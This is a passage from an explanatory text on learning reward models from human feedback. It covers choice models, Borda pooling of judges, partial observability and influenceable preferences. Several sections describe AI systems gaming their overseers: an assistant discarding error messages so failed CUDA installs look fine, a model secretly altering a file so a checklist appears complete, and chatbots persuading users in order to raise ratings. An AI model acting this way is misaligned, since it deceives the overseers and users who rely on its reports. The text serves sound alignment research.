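Even when the logistic model is right, choices alone can't distinguish someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully from someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly. This is because the probability depends only on the product of β and the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 with a β of 1 gives a probability of 88%, and so does a gap of 4 with a β of 0.5.

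Developers usually set β to 1, so differences in judges' consistency affect the scale of the scores instead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that changing β has the same effect as rescaling the reward. This is harmless for one person whose consistency never changes, because doubling every score does not change which behaviour is best. It matters if the developer combines the score with something that has its own scale, such as a separate penalty for unsafe answers, because the balance between the two then depends partly on how consistent the judges were.

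The learned reward also depends on how consistently people judge different things. Suppose judges pick the funnier of two jokes 90% of the time but the more accurate of two medical explanations only 60% of the time, because most of them cannot tell which is accurate. With β fixed at 1, the reward gap is 2.2 for the jokes and 0.4 for the explanations, more than five times as large for the jokes, although the judges might care far more about their health. A policy could then gain more reward by improving its humour than its accuracy.

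### Judging decisions or results

The logistic model needs a value for each option, and for a film clip this is usually the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge clips differently, and they compare two clips as an example. In one, a car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost points for touching the wall, so the usual model predicts that people prefer the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second, because they can see that the first car is about to crash.

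They propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [points during the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest total that the system could still earn from that point. Take a robot that loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal, and suppose it is five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. It loses 2 points in each, so the usual model predicts an even split. By regret, the clips are far apart:

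- Towards the goal: −5 − [−2 + (−3)] = 0
- Away from the goal: −5 − [−2 + (−7)] = 4

Putting the difference of 4 into the logistic function gives a 98% chance that people prefer the robot that is going the right way.

The models also treat luck differently. Buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision, even if the ticket wins. The sum of results favours a clip of someone buying the winning ticket, but the full form of regret does not.

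To test the idea, Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons of clips from a simple grid-based task. Regret predicted the choices better than the sum of results did, and the reward functions they learned with it led to behaviour that fitted people's preferences better. They also proved that, with unlimited comparisons, choices based on regret always contain enough information to find the best behaviour. Choices based on sums don't always, for instance when each clip shows only a single step. (The favourable result above compares complete courses of behaviour from their starting point, which avoids this problem.)

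The regret model relies on the demanding assumption that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true where people have less expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. If so, two teams could show the same clips to the same people and get different data because they worded the instructions differently.

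The difference matters most for short excerpts, such as the one- to two-second clips of Hopper. When two clips start from the same situation, run to the end and involve no chance, regret and the sum of results give the same predictions. Rankings of complete answers to one request are close to this case if the conversation ends there. If an answer affects what the user does next, a judge who considers those effects is estimating V(end), even if the developer's model has no such term.

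### When any goal fits

All these models assume that people at least tend to choose what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can still infer without that assumption, when trying to learn people's goals and their irrationality together.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a goal combined with a *planner*, which turns the goal into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behavior. Even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible goal fits, because for any goal there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behavior. For example, a person who saves carefully could have the goal of going bankrupt and a planner that fails to pursue it.

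One could respond by choosing the simplest explanation, which usually works in science. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the goal and planner. Any such description is enough to reproduce the person's conduct, since one can just run the planner on the goal. The program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the conduct alone. Some absurd explanations come very close to that minimum:

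- the person wants nothing and just behaves this way;
- the person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what they do;
- the person wants, at every moment, to avoid what they do, and always fails.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to include how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this part of their argument as a conjecture based on examples. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

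The formal argument also implies that if a sensible goal and planner explain someone's conduct, so do the opposite goal and a planner that always picks whatever serves its goal least. The second explanation needs a program only a few lines longer. The logistic model has the same problem on a small scale. Someone who picks tea over coffee 88% of the time may value tea 2 points more, with a β of 1. Or they may value coffee 2 points more, with a β of −1, and usually choose the drink they like less. Multiplying β by tea's advantage over coffee gives 2 in both cases, so the model predicts the same choices. The standard model excludes the second reading by requiring β to be positive, but no record of choices can justify that requirement.

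Inferring the wrong preferences could have very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about a system that has no information about which goal is right. For any policy such a system follows, there is some goal under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

*Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later online post by one of the two, considers the objection that more evidence would reveal what a person wants. In its example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a game of poker, either because she wants money and expects to win, or because she wants Bob and expects to lose to him. The post argues that watching how she responds when he flirts with her, or asking her closest friends, only helps because people already share assumptions about one another, such as that people usually tell close friends the truth. Without such assumptions, Alice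 could love Bob and still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants his money. Such an agent is possible, though nobody would recognise her as human.

The same reasoning suggests a solution to the problem, which the post calls "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People largely agree about when someone is angry, or that being drunk impairs judgement, so their assumptions about each other must be similar. If a system could learn these assumptions, it could rule out the absurd explanations and infer what a particular person wants.

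In the comments, one reader objected that this only moves the problem, because the assumptions people use to interpret each other are also hidden, and behavior doesn't reveal them any more uniquely than it reveals goals. The assumptions can also be wrong. If someone misjudges what a friend would want after long reflection, a system that copied that judgment would copy the mistake. The author conceded that the assumptions are no easier to extract than the preferences, but proposed looking inside the brain, where two people who behave identically might have different mental models labelled "better" and "worse". The reader doubted that neuroscience could do this within ten years, but still called it the most promising approach.

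The proof is sound, but it mainly rules out learning what people want from observation alone, which working methods don't attempt. A developer who asks a judge to pick the better answer can reasonably assume that the judge is trying to do so, and this excludes the reversed goal and most of the other absurd explanations. The assumption is much weaker for someone who keeps scrolling, because nobody asked them a question. They may be enjoying the feed or unable to stop, and the two explanations call for opposite changes to the product.

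### Models that are nearly right

Skalse and Abate study how accurate these assumptions have to be in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from behaviour. They write that fully explaining how human preferences lead to behaviour would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, so every usable choice model will be wrong to some extent. Most models assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that people give extra weight to the present. Developers could tolerate a small error in the choice model if it produced only a small error in the inferred goal, but if it produced a large one, the method would be unreliable however much data they had.

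Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred goal, but better models reduced the errors. Improving the choice model is therefore worthwhile even if it never becomes exact. Learning the choice model from data along with the goal is harder. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and met significant practical difficulties.

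Skalse and Abate expect that nobody will fully remove ambiguity and wrong assumptions from this kind of inference, "except possibly in very narrow domains". A narrow domain helps because the choice model only has to describe one kind of decision. A programmer who accepts a line of suggested code probably wanted that line, and the tool's developer can check by seeing whether the programmer later deletes it. No single rule like this covers everything people ask a general chatbot to do.

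### Pooling different people

The formulas so far describe one person, but developers usually fit one set of scores to the combined reactions of many people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a reaction but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the judge's mood, or the instructions the judge was following.

When hidden context varies, the fitted scores rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by its average probability of beating the other outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, and for a model that can give each output any score.

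Suppose a chatbot can respond to a sensitive question with a blunt answer, a cautious answer or a refusal. Sixty per cent of users like the blunt answer best, then the cautious one, then the refusal. The other 40% like the cautious answer best, then the refusal, then the blunt answer. Every user always chooses according to their ranking. The blunt answer would win a head-to-head vote against either alternative by 60 to 40. But the cautious answer gets 40% against the blunt answer and 100% against the refusal, an average of 70%, while the blunt answer averages 60% and the refusal 20%. The cautious answer therefore gets the highest score, about 1.55, against 1.24 for the blunt answer and 0 for the refusal.

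| Comparison | Users who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt or cautious | 60% | 42% |
| Blunt or refusal | 60% | 78% |
| Cautious or refusal | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong, and the first has the wrong winner, but the averages are exactly right. The blunt answer's two predictions average 60%, the same as its real average. Training raises or lowers an output's score whenever its predicted average differs from its real one, so it stops only when the two match for every output. An output with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so the scores must rank the outputs in the same order as the averages do.

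The result may be good in this example, since nobody puts the cautious answer last, while 40% of users put the blunt one last. But it depends on the refusal being among the options. If the developer never shows refusals, the blunt answer beats the cautious one 60 to 40, even though the users and the two answers are the same. The choice of trial outputs therefore affects how a reward model ranks outputs inside the tested range, as well as how it extrapolates to those outside.

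Judges can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer, the cautious answer's average falls from 70% to 40%, the refusal's rises to 50%, and the blunt answer wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences like this. A different voting rule would not remove every difficulty. Lambert cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy a few basic fairness criteria at once.

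The Borda count also ignores how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when the grant comes up and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it then raises value by 3.2 points on average. If the 20% gain only 2 points, mentioning it lowers value by 0.4 points on average. Both cases produce the same comparisons, with 80% against mentioning the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when there is hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average value, even with unlimited data.

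Pooling does less harm when the disagreement is just noise. If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, the fitted scores usually rank the outputs by their average values. Giving more weight to strong preferences is not always better. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran their main experiment on a public dataset from Anthropic. Judges had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The combined data given to the reward model does not include which criterion the judges used in each comparison. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether each model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe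 one. For harmless requests, they measured how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the judges had found more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

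The last row shows their remedy, distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when the data contains conflicting reactions to similar answers. The developer then uses a score near the bottom of the range, so an answer does well only if it would satisfy nearly everyone. This roughly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered agreement on helpfulness by 2 points. All of the benefit came from using the low score. Without it, the same model scored the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model trained on the combined data. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them. Always using the low end would discourage answers that a minority strongly dislikes, even if most people find them useful.

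These problems are serious only if people want different things from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, looked for evidence in PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers across 75 countries. The participants had described, in a few sentences of their own, how an AI system should always behave. One of the researchers sorted their answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

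These low percentages are weaker evidence of disagreement than they look. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who doesn't mention politeness may still want it. The sorting was also partly subjective, since a second person who sorted a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Participants disagreed most clearly about values that some asked for and others rejected. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 131 wanted it to, 76 did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Some asked for warmth and emotional support, while others found the idea creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships. Participants also disagreed about safety restrictions on what a model may say, with 106 in favour and 38 against. Some opponents called the restrictions censorship.

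People who asked for the same thing also meant different things by it. Some who asked for truthfulness wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side of a question, and others wanted facts even if they were unpopular. A reward model that learned from all of them would learn some mixture of these meanings.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that current training methods fail to identify what people want, citing as evidence that chatbots still invent things although users clearly demand accuracy. That evidence is ambiguous, because a developer can know that users want accuracy and still be unable to build a model that is always accurate. They also did not train or test a reward model on the answers, so they show that people's wishes conflict but not how much those conflicts degrade a learned target.

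Many participants attached conditions to their wishes, for example that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that comparisons are unlikely to capture such conditions. A reward model can learn some of them, because it scores each answer together with the request and can score a human-sounding reply higher when someone has asked for one. It can't learn wishes that users leave unstated. If the 131 people who wanted a human-like AI and the 76 who did not compared a human-like answer with a plain one, the human-like answer would win 63% of the time. Under the standard choice model, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores would be about 0.5, the same as if everyone mildly preferred the human-like answer.

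## When people cannot see or judge what the system did

A reaction can't contain information that the person didn't have. Someone who approves of a robot's grasp without seeing whether the hand touched the object has only reported how the grasp looked. If the choice model treats that approval as a judgment of the grasp itself, the learned target will be wrong no matter how many people react.

OpenAI had this problem in 2017, in the same project as the backflip. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged it on video. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They didn't have to change how people compared clips or how the software fitted the scores.

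That fix was possible because the researchers knew what the hand was really doing. Users of a chat assistant often can't check what it did. Lang and colleagues point out that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it read, and that software agents do much of their work in the background.

### How good it looks

Lang and colleagues analyze a case in which a system goes through a sequence of events *s*, and a person sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file. The person assigns a probability, B(s′ | o), to each sequence that could have produced that observation. They value the observation at the average value of these sequences, weighted by probability, and choose between two observations by the usual logistic rule.

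The developer's software assumes that the person saw everything. With full sight, comparisons would determine the value of every course of behaviour, up to a constant. With partial sight, the software learns this instead:

G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Here G is the real value of a sequence and *o* is what the person sees when *s* happens. Two sequences that look the same get the same score, even if one is a success and the other a disaster. A policy trained on these scores maximises how good its behaviour looks.

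The person overestimates a sequence if G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it if G_obs is lower. Averaged over everything a policy does, this gives

how good it looks = how good it is + average overestimate − average underestimate

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two faults, each measured against the policy that is really best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy looks better than the best policy, and people overestimate it more.
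- *Overjustification*: the policy is worse than the best policy, but people underestimate it less.

Overjustification is harder to recognise as a fault because it leaves people better informed. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student spends the whole hour reporting on the past week, though fifteen minutes would be enough. The adviser understands the work very well, but the work suffers because the two of them never discuss what to do next.

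The main theorem concerns cases where training selects a policy that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above, because the selected policy's apparent value minus its real value must be larger than the same difference for the best policy. It can be larger only if the average overestimate is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or the average underestimate is lower, which is overjustification.

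The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited and that people follow the logistic rule. It also assumes that people don't know which policy they are judging. If they knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, they could work out its average result and judge it correctly without watching it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be tiny. A policy counts as "deceptive" if it gains from people's false beliefs, whether or not it intends to deceive. The analysis leaves out systems that report their own results to people, although such reports would be a more direct way to mislead them.

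Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same problem because it fits the same mistaken choices.

### The hidden installation error

In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working copy of CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5 points.

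The person sees only the log. The assistant can add a short instruction to its command that discards error messages, and the log then looks the same whether the installation failed or the assistant stopped after the drivers. The person dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure loses a further *r* points. Suppose *r* is 1 and the installation works half the time.

When the log confirms the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the person thinks there is a probability *h* that the assistant hid a failure and a probability 1 − *h* that it never tried to install CUDA. A hidden failure is worth −5 and not trying is worth 1, so the person values the log at 1 − 6*h*. At *h* = 50%, the assistant's options compare as follows.

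| Behaviour | Real value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors. A logged failure always scores −4, while a hidden one scores −2 because the person allows for an innocent explanation.

The assistant gains nothing from hiding errors once the silent log looks as bad to the person as a visible failure. This happens when 1 − 6h = −4, so *h* is 5/6, or about 83%. A person can therefore be 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure and still teach the assistant to conceal failures. The general threshold is 5 / (5 + r), where *r* is larger the more the person minds concealment. It falls to 50% when *r* is 5 and 20% when *r* is 20. Lang and colleagues also trained policies on the choices of a simulated person, and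 the behaviour switched exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

Greater suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1 point, while trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5 on average. But if *h* is 90%, stopping looks like a probable cover-up and scores −4.4. In this case of overjustification, the assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the logged error shows that it hid nothing.

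If *h* is below 83%, the system learns to hide errors instead. It never learns to stop, whatever the level of suspicion, because trying with errors hidden always looks better than stopping. When an attempt with errors hidden fails, it leaves the same log as stopping, and occasionally an attempt produces a working copy of CUDA.

### Knowing what people believe

Part of the problem is that the software is designed as if the person sees everything the system did. If it had an exact model of the person's beliefs, it could search for values that explain their choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes identifies the person's real values, up to a constant, and sometimes leaves several incompatible answers.

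The inference fails when an assistant installs CUDA and a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Suppose the person who sees this log thinks both cases are equally likely. Each is actually worth 10 points for the installation, so the person values the log at 10. They would value it the same if success with error messages switched off were worth 1,000 and ordinary success were worth −980. A person with those values would make the same choices in every comparison, so no amount of data can rule those values out. A system that inferred them would hide errors even if it modeled the person's beliefs perfectly.

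In general, the software can add any set of values that averages to zero under the person's beliefs for every observation, as long as the value of a sequence is still the sum of the rewards for its individual moments. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the *ambiguity*.

In a second example, the restriction is enough to remove the ambiguity. The assistant installs Python, a programming language, and then either installs or skips NumPy, a mathematics library for it. By default, the log records NumPy only if the installation fails, so a successful installation looks the same as skipping it. The assistant can also produce a long log that records success, but the person dislikes reading it. Every moment in a sequence that skips NumPy also occurs in sequences the person can recognise, so the software can infer the value of skipping from their other choices. The software is also given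 how likely the person thinks each explanation is, so it can then work out the value of a successful installation with the default log.

Lang and colleagues tested two cases of each example on a simulated person, with a penalty of 1 for hidden errors or the long log. They compared ordinary RLHF with a version given the person's beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | What the person suspects when the log is silent | Best behaviour | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with beliefs known |
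|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Hidden failure, 50% | Install, log errors | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | Hidden failure, 90% | Stop after drivers | Installs, logs errors | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 90% | Install with short log | Skips NumPy | Installs with short log |
| NumPy, 50% | Quiet success, 10% | Install with short log | Installs with long log | Installs with short log |

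Giving the software the simulated person's beliefs restored the best behaviour in three of the four cases. But the theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and the researchers attribute the success in the second to luck. The method therefore worked as the theory predicts in only two cases, both from the same example. The software also received the person's exact choice probabilities, which no finite set of comparisons would supply.

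The beliefs would also be hard to obtain. For each log, the developer would need the probability that a particular person assigns to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in these probabilities lead to only small errors in the inferred values when there is no ambiguity. When there is ambiguity, some of the values that fit the person's choices lead to policies even worse than those from ordinary RLHF.

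### What evaluators notice

People don't carry probabilities for whole sequences of events in their heads. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose describing beliefs by *features* instead, such as whether code is simple, valid or insecure. The value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's reaction depends on the features they think are present. If a developer knew that an evaluator had mistaken a hand in front of a ball for a grasp, the software could attribute the approval to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

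The paper applies this to a security flaw that an evaluator fails to notice. Say the evaluator gives the flawed program 1 point for being valid. If they never notice a flaw, their scores don't show how they feel about flaws. A system could conclude that flaws are good and still fit every score.

If the evaluator notices the flaw in a second, similar program and scores it −9, the difference of 10 points shows how much a flaw lowers their score. If the system knows that the evaluator missed the flaw in the first program, it can subtract 10 points there too, so the mistaken reaction does no harm.

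It is hard to find out what each evaluator notices. Lang and Forré suggest using a large, capable AI model, whose internal activity would represent the features of the behaviour. A second copy, told to think "like a typical human evaluator", would represent what the person believes. The model wouldn't need to use the person's concepts, as long as a linear formula could correctly translate its features into theirs, including when the person is mistaken.

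They call the matching of mistakes the most speculative part of the proposal. A model can imitate what a person would say without sharing the person's beliefs internally. Some language models, for example, represent a statement as false while asserting it. Such a model would say that the code looks fine while its internal features still represented the flaw, so the software would wrongly treat the evaluator as having noticed it. The paper includes no experiment to test the proposal.

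Lang and colleagues mention some more direct remedies. People could inspect everything the system did in a few cases, which takes a lot of work, and do quicker, partial inspections in many others. They could also question the system about what they couldn't see, but this only helps if the answers are true, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

### Experiments with people and language models

The software-installation examples use simulated people and a handful of possible events, but some experiments from 2024 suggest that language models behave similarly. As Lang and Forré recount, Wen and colleagues studied people who judged computer programs and answers to questions but had too little time or expertise to check them properly. Models trained on human feedback led these people to overrate the work. Denison and colleagues found that a model altered a file without a simulated evaluator's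 knowledge, so that a checklist appeared complete. Lang and colleagues count both as evidence of deceptive inflation. The models are now old, so the results show that the effect can occur but not how common it is in current systems.

Kongsilp's study of nightly retraining used versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each day a model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to its attempts. A *judge*, acting as a reward model, then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and at night the model trained to repeat those.

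Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", lasting up to a year, but only some of them learned from users' reactions. The judges were:

- the true outcome, which a deployed system wouldn't normally have;
- the simulated user's verdict, read without error;
- the model's own review of its attempt;
- the model's own review, with the user's words included;
- a separate classifier that read the user's reaction and never saw what the model had done.

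Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for a product that fits a request and buys it. In the first experiment, the user knew whether the purchase was right and said so in a fixed sentence, but stayed silent 20% of the time. The scores are out of 100 and come from tasks the model never trained on.

| Judge | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
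| True outcome | 63 |
| User's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| Model's own review | 27 |
| Model's own review, with the user's words | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The models that reviewed their own work improved for about a week, reaching averages of 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, then lost most of the gain. In a separate test over a year, five models that were given the user's words ended at an average of 5, below their starting level, while one model trained on true outcomes ended at 61. Some of the gap may come from a difference in training. Models trained with any judge other than the true outcome got a second try at tasks they had failed, and extra training on the successful retries.

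Almost all of the improvement in WebShop came from learning to complete a purchase. Untrained models bought something in 19% of the test tasks, and models trained on true outcomes bought something in 99%. The products they chose matched the requests no better. When a life "collapsed", the model had stopped buying. A model can gain or lose such a simple habit after very few examples, and harder skills may be less fragile.

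### Thanks for trying

The separate classifier was meant to avoid the problems of self-review. Its first version worked reasonably well with users who spoke plainly. Kongsilp then made the simulated users more lifelike by letting them complain, reply vaguely or give up politely. For example, they gave up half the time after an attempt that ended without a purchase. A new version of the classifier, trained on a wider range of reactions, mistook some of these polite exits for approval.

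One shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper replied "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The classifier gave the attempt full marks with 92% confidence. On the first night, three of the five models each learned from between one and three such cases. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The other two models reached 55 and 57.

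Kongsilp rebuilt the classifier to check first whether a reaction clearly judged the result, and to score only the reactions that did. On 2,622 recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that it counted as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. This isn't an independent test, because the reactions came from the same simulated users that had exposed the problem, and the instructions for labelling the new training data included an example almost identical to the loafers reply. A larger classifier might have the same problem. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the training data classified half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval, although it had generated them.

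With the rebuilt classifier, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the score of 63 for models trained on true outcomes. The fifth model collapsed after learning from a single exchange on the first night in which the user politely gave up.

The four good models then declined too, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their training examples were failures. Because clear approval was rare, they got only about two new examples a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the models trained on true outcomes. This shortage may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this, and models in an earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer examples.

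### When the customer cannot check

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp removed this advantage by using τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The model changes flight bookings and shop orders in a database, and the customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation. The benchmark checks the database to determine whether the model completed the task.

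One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't do it, but the customer thanked it warmly in French and English, and the classifier gave the attempt the maximum score with 99% confidence. The classifier was right that the customer was satisfied. Over 30 days, 80% of the conversations the classifier accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the model.

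Customers could even thank an agent more often when it fails than when it succeeds. In an earlier check on untrained models, the classifier found clear approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of completed ones. One likely reason is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers seldom thank an agent for refusing.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks that the 1.7-billion-parameter models completed, averaged over three lives.

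| | Before training | After 30 days on customers' reactions | After 30 days on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 25–28 | 2 | 35 |
| Retail | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| Telecom (never practised) | 32–33 | 8 | 10 |
| All tasks | 23 | 4 | 13 |

Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall score, so false thanks can't explain the whole fall. About three quarters of the correct examples came from airline tasks, and the models seem to have improved on those while getting worse at everything else. The overall difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically reliable with three models in each group. The difference on airline tasks is much clearer, since all three models trained on true outcomes finished at 35%, while those trained on reactions finished at 6%, 0% and 0%.

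The smaller models didn't show the same pattern. Those trained on reactions fell from 21% to 15% overall, while those trained on true outcomes fell slightly more, to 13%. There was also no untrained group for measuring how much scores drift on their own.

In this case, the model only copied attempts that someone had already liked, and that was enough to fill its training data with failures. In the hidden installation error, training instead searches for whatever looks best.

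### Failures in the training data

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop lives, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (correlation −0.81). The correlation was −0.61 after excluding the lives trained on true outcomes, which had no failures in their training examples and all ended near 63.

Kongsilp describes the relationship as partly circular, because bad training data lowers the model's score and a low-scoring model produces more bad training data. Once a model has stopped buying, all its attempts fail, so any attempt the judge accepts is a failed one.

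The first night is better evidence, because every model started at about the same level. Of the 20 models that learned from a classifier's reading of reactions, seven trained on at least one failure that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and the classifier had never accepted any examples for it. The classifier seldom accepted more than a few attempts on the first night, so a single mistake could make up most of what a model trained on.

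The study has one author, who designed both the WebShop users and the classifier that interpreted them. Real customers may complain more readily, and larger models may be better at judging their own work. The code and data are public, so other researchers can test both possibilities.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later instead of what they say at the time. A customer who thanks the assistant may still return the shoes, or call again when the cancelled flight appears on a bill. These actions could reveal results that the customer couldn't see during the conversation, but only after a delay. Kongsilp hasn't tested whether a model can learn from them over long periods.

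## When outputs change the people who judge them

A person's reaction to an output can be misleading even when they see everything the system did, because the output may have changed their mood, beliefs or preferences before they judged it. Training rewards only the reaction, so a given reaction earns the same reward whether the answer satisfied a preference the person already had or changed how they judged it.

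Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a business plan and would rate a frank list of the plan's problems 6 out of 10. If the chatbot instead convinces the user that the plan is brilliant, the user may rate the answer 9. An answer that fixed the plan might also get a 9, and the two ratings would look identical in the training data. This can happen without any intent by the chatbot, because varied answers are tried during training, some may be persuasive by chance, and those that score well are reinforced.

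Developers can't simply forbid influence, because people often want it. Students hope a tutor will change what they believe, and patients hope a therapist will change how they feel.

### Which version of the person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose judgment should count when a system can change the person judging it. Standard reinforcement learning scores every action with one reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give a person a separate reward function for each *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how the person scores an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

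In their simplest example, Bob is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. Each day, a system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. He values being shown the theories at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose being left alone is worth 0 to him in either state, he starts in his natural state, and the system runs for ten days.

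| Who judges each day | Never show the theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is that day | 0 | 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

In the first row, Bob loses 100 points on the first day and gains 100 on each of the other nine. The best policy depends on which version of Bob judges it. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning no policy is best according to every version of the person that the system could produce.

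Existing training methods already use one or another of these versions, though no one decided which. A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise clicks follows the first row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Fitting a reward model once and then training a chatbot on it over long conversations is closer to the second. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF for chatbots to the third, since labelers judge an answer after reading it, when it has already affected them. Under that rule, the system is rewarded for showing Bob the theories even if it runs for a single day.

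Judging outputs by the original Bob's preferences can keep people from changing their views, even though it looks like the safest choice in this example. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer fits the reward model, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one, and if he later changes his mind, it changes it back.

Counting only a person's earlier judgments can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates it. He now scores every day at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only the earlier Derek's scores.

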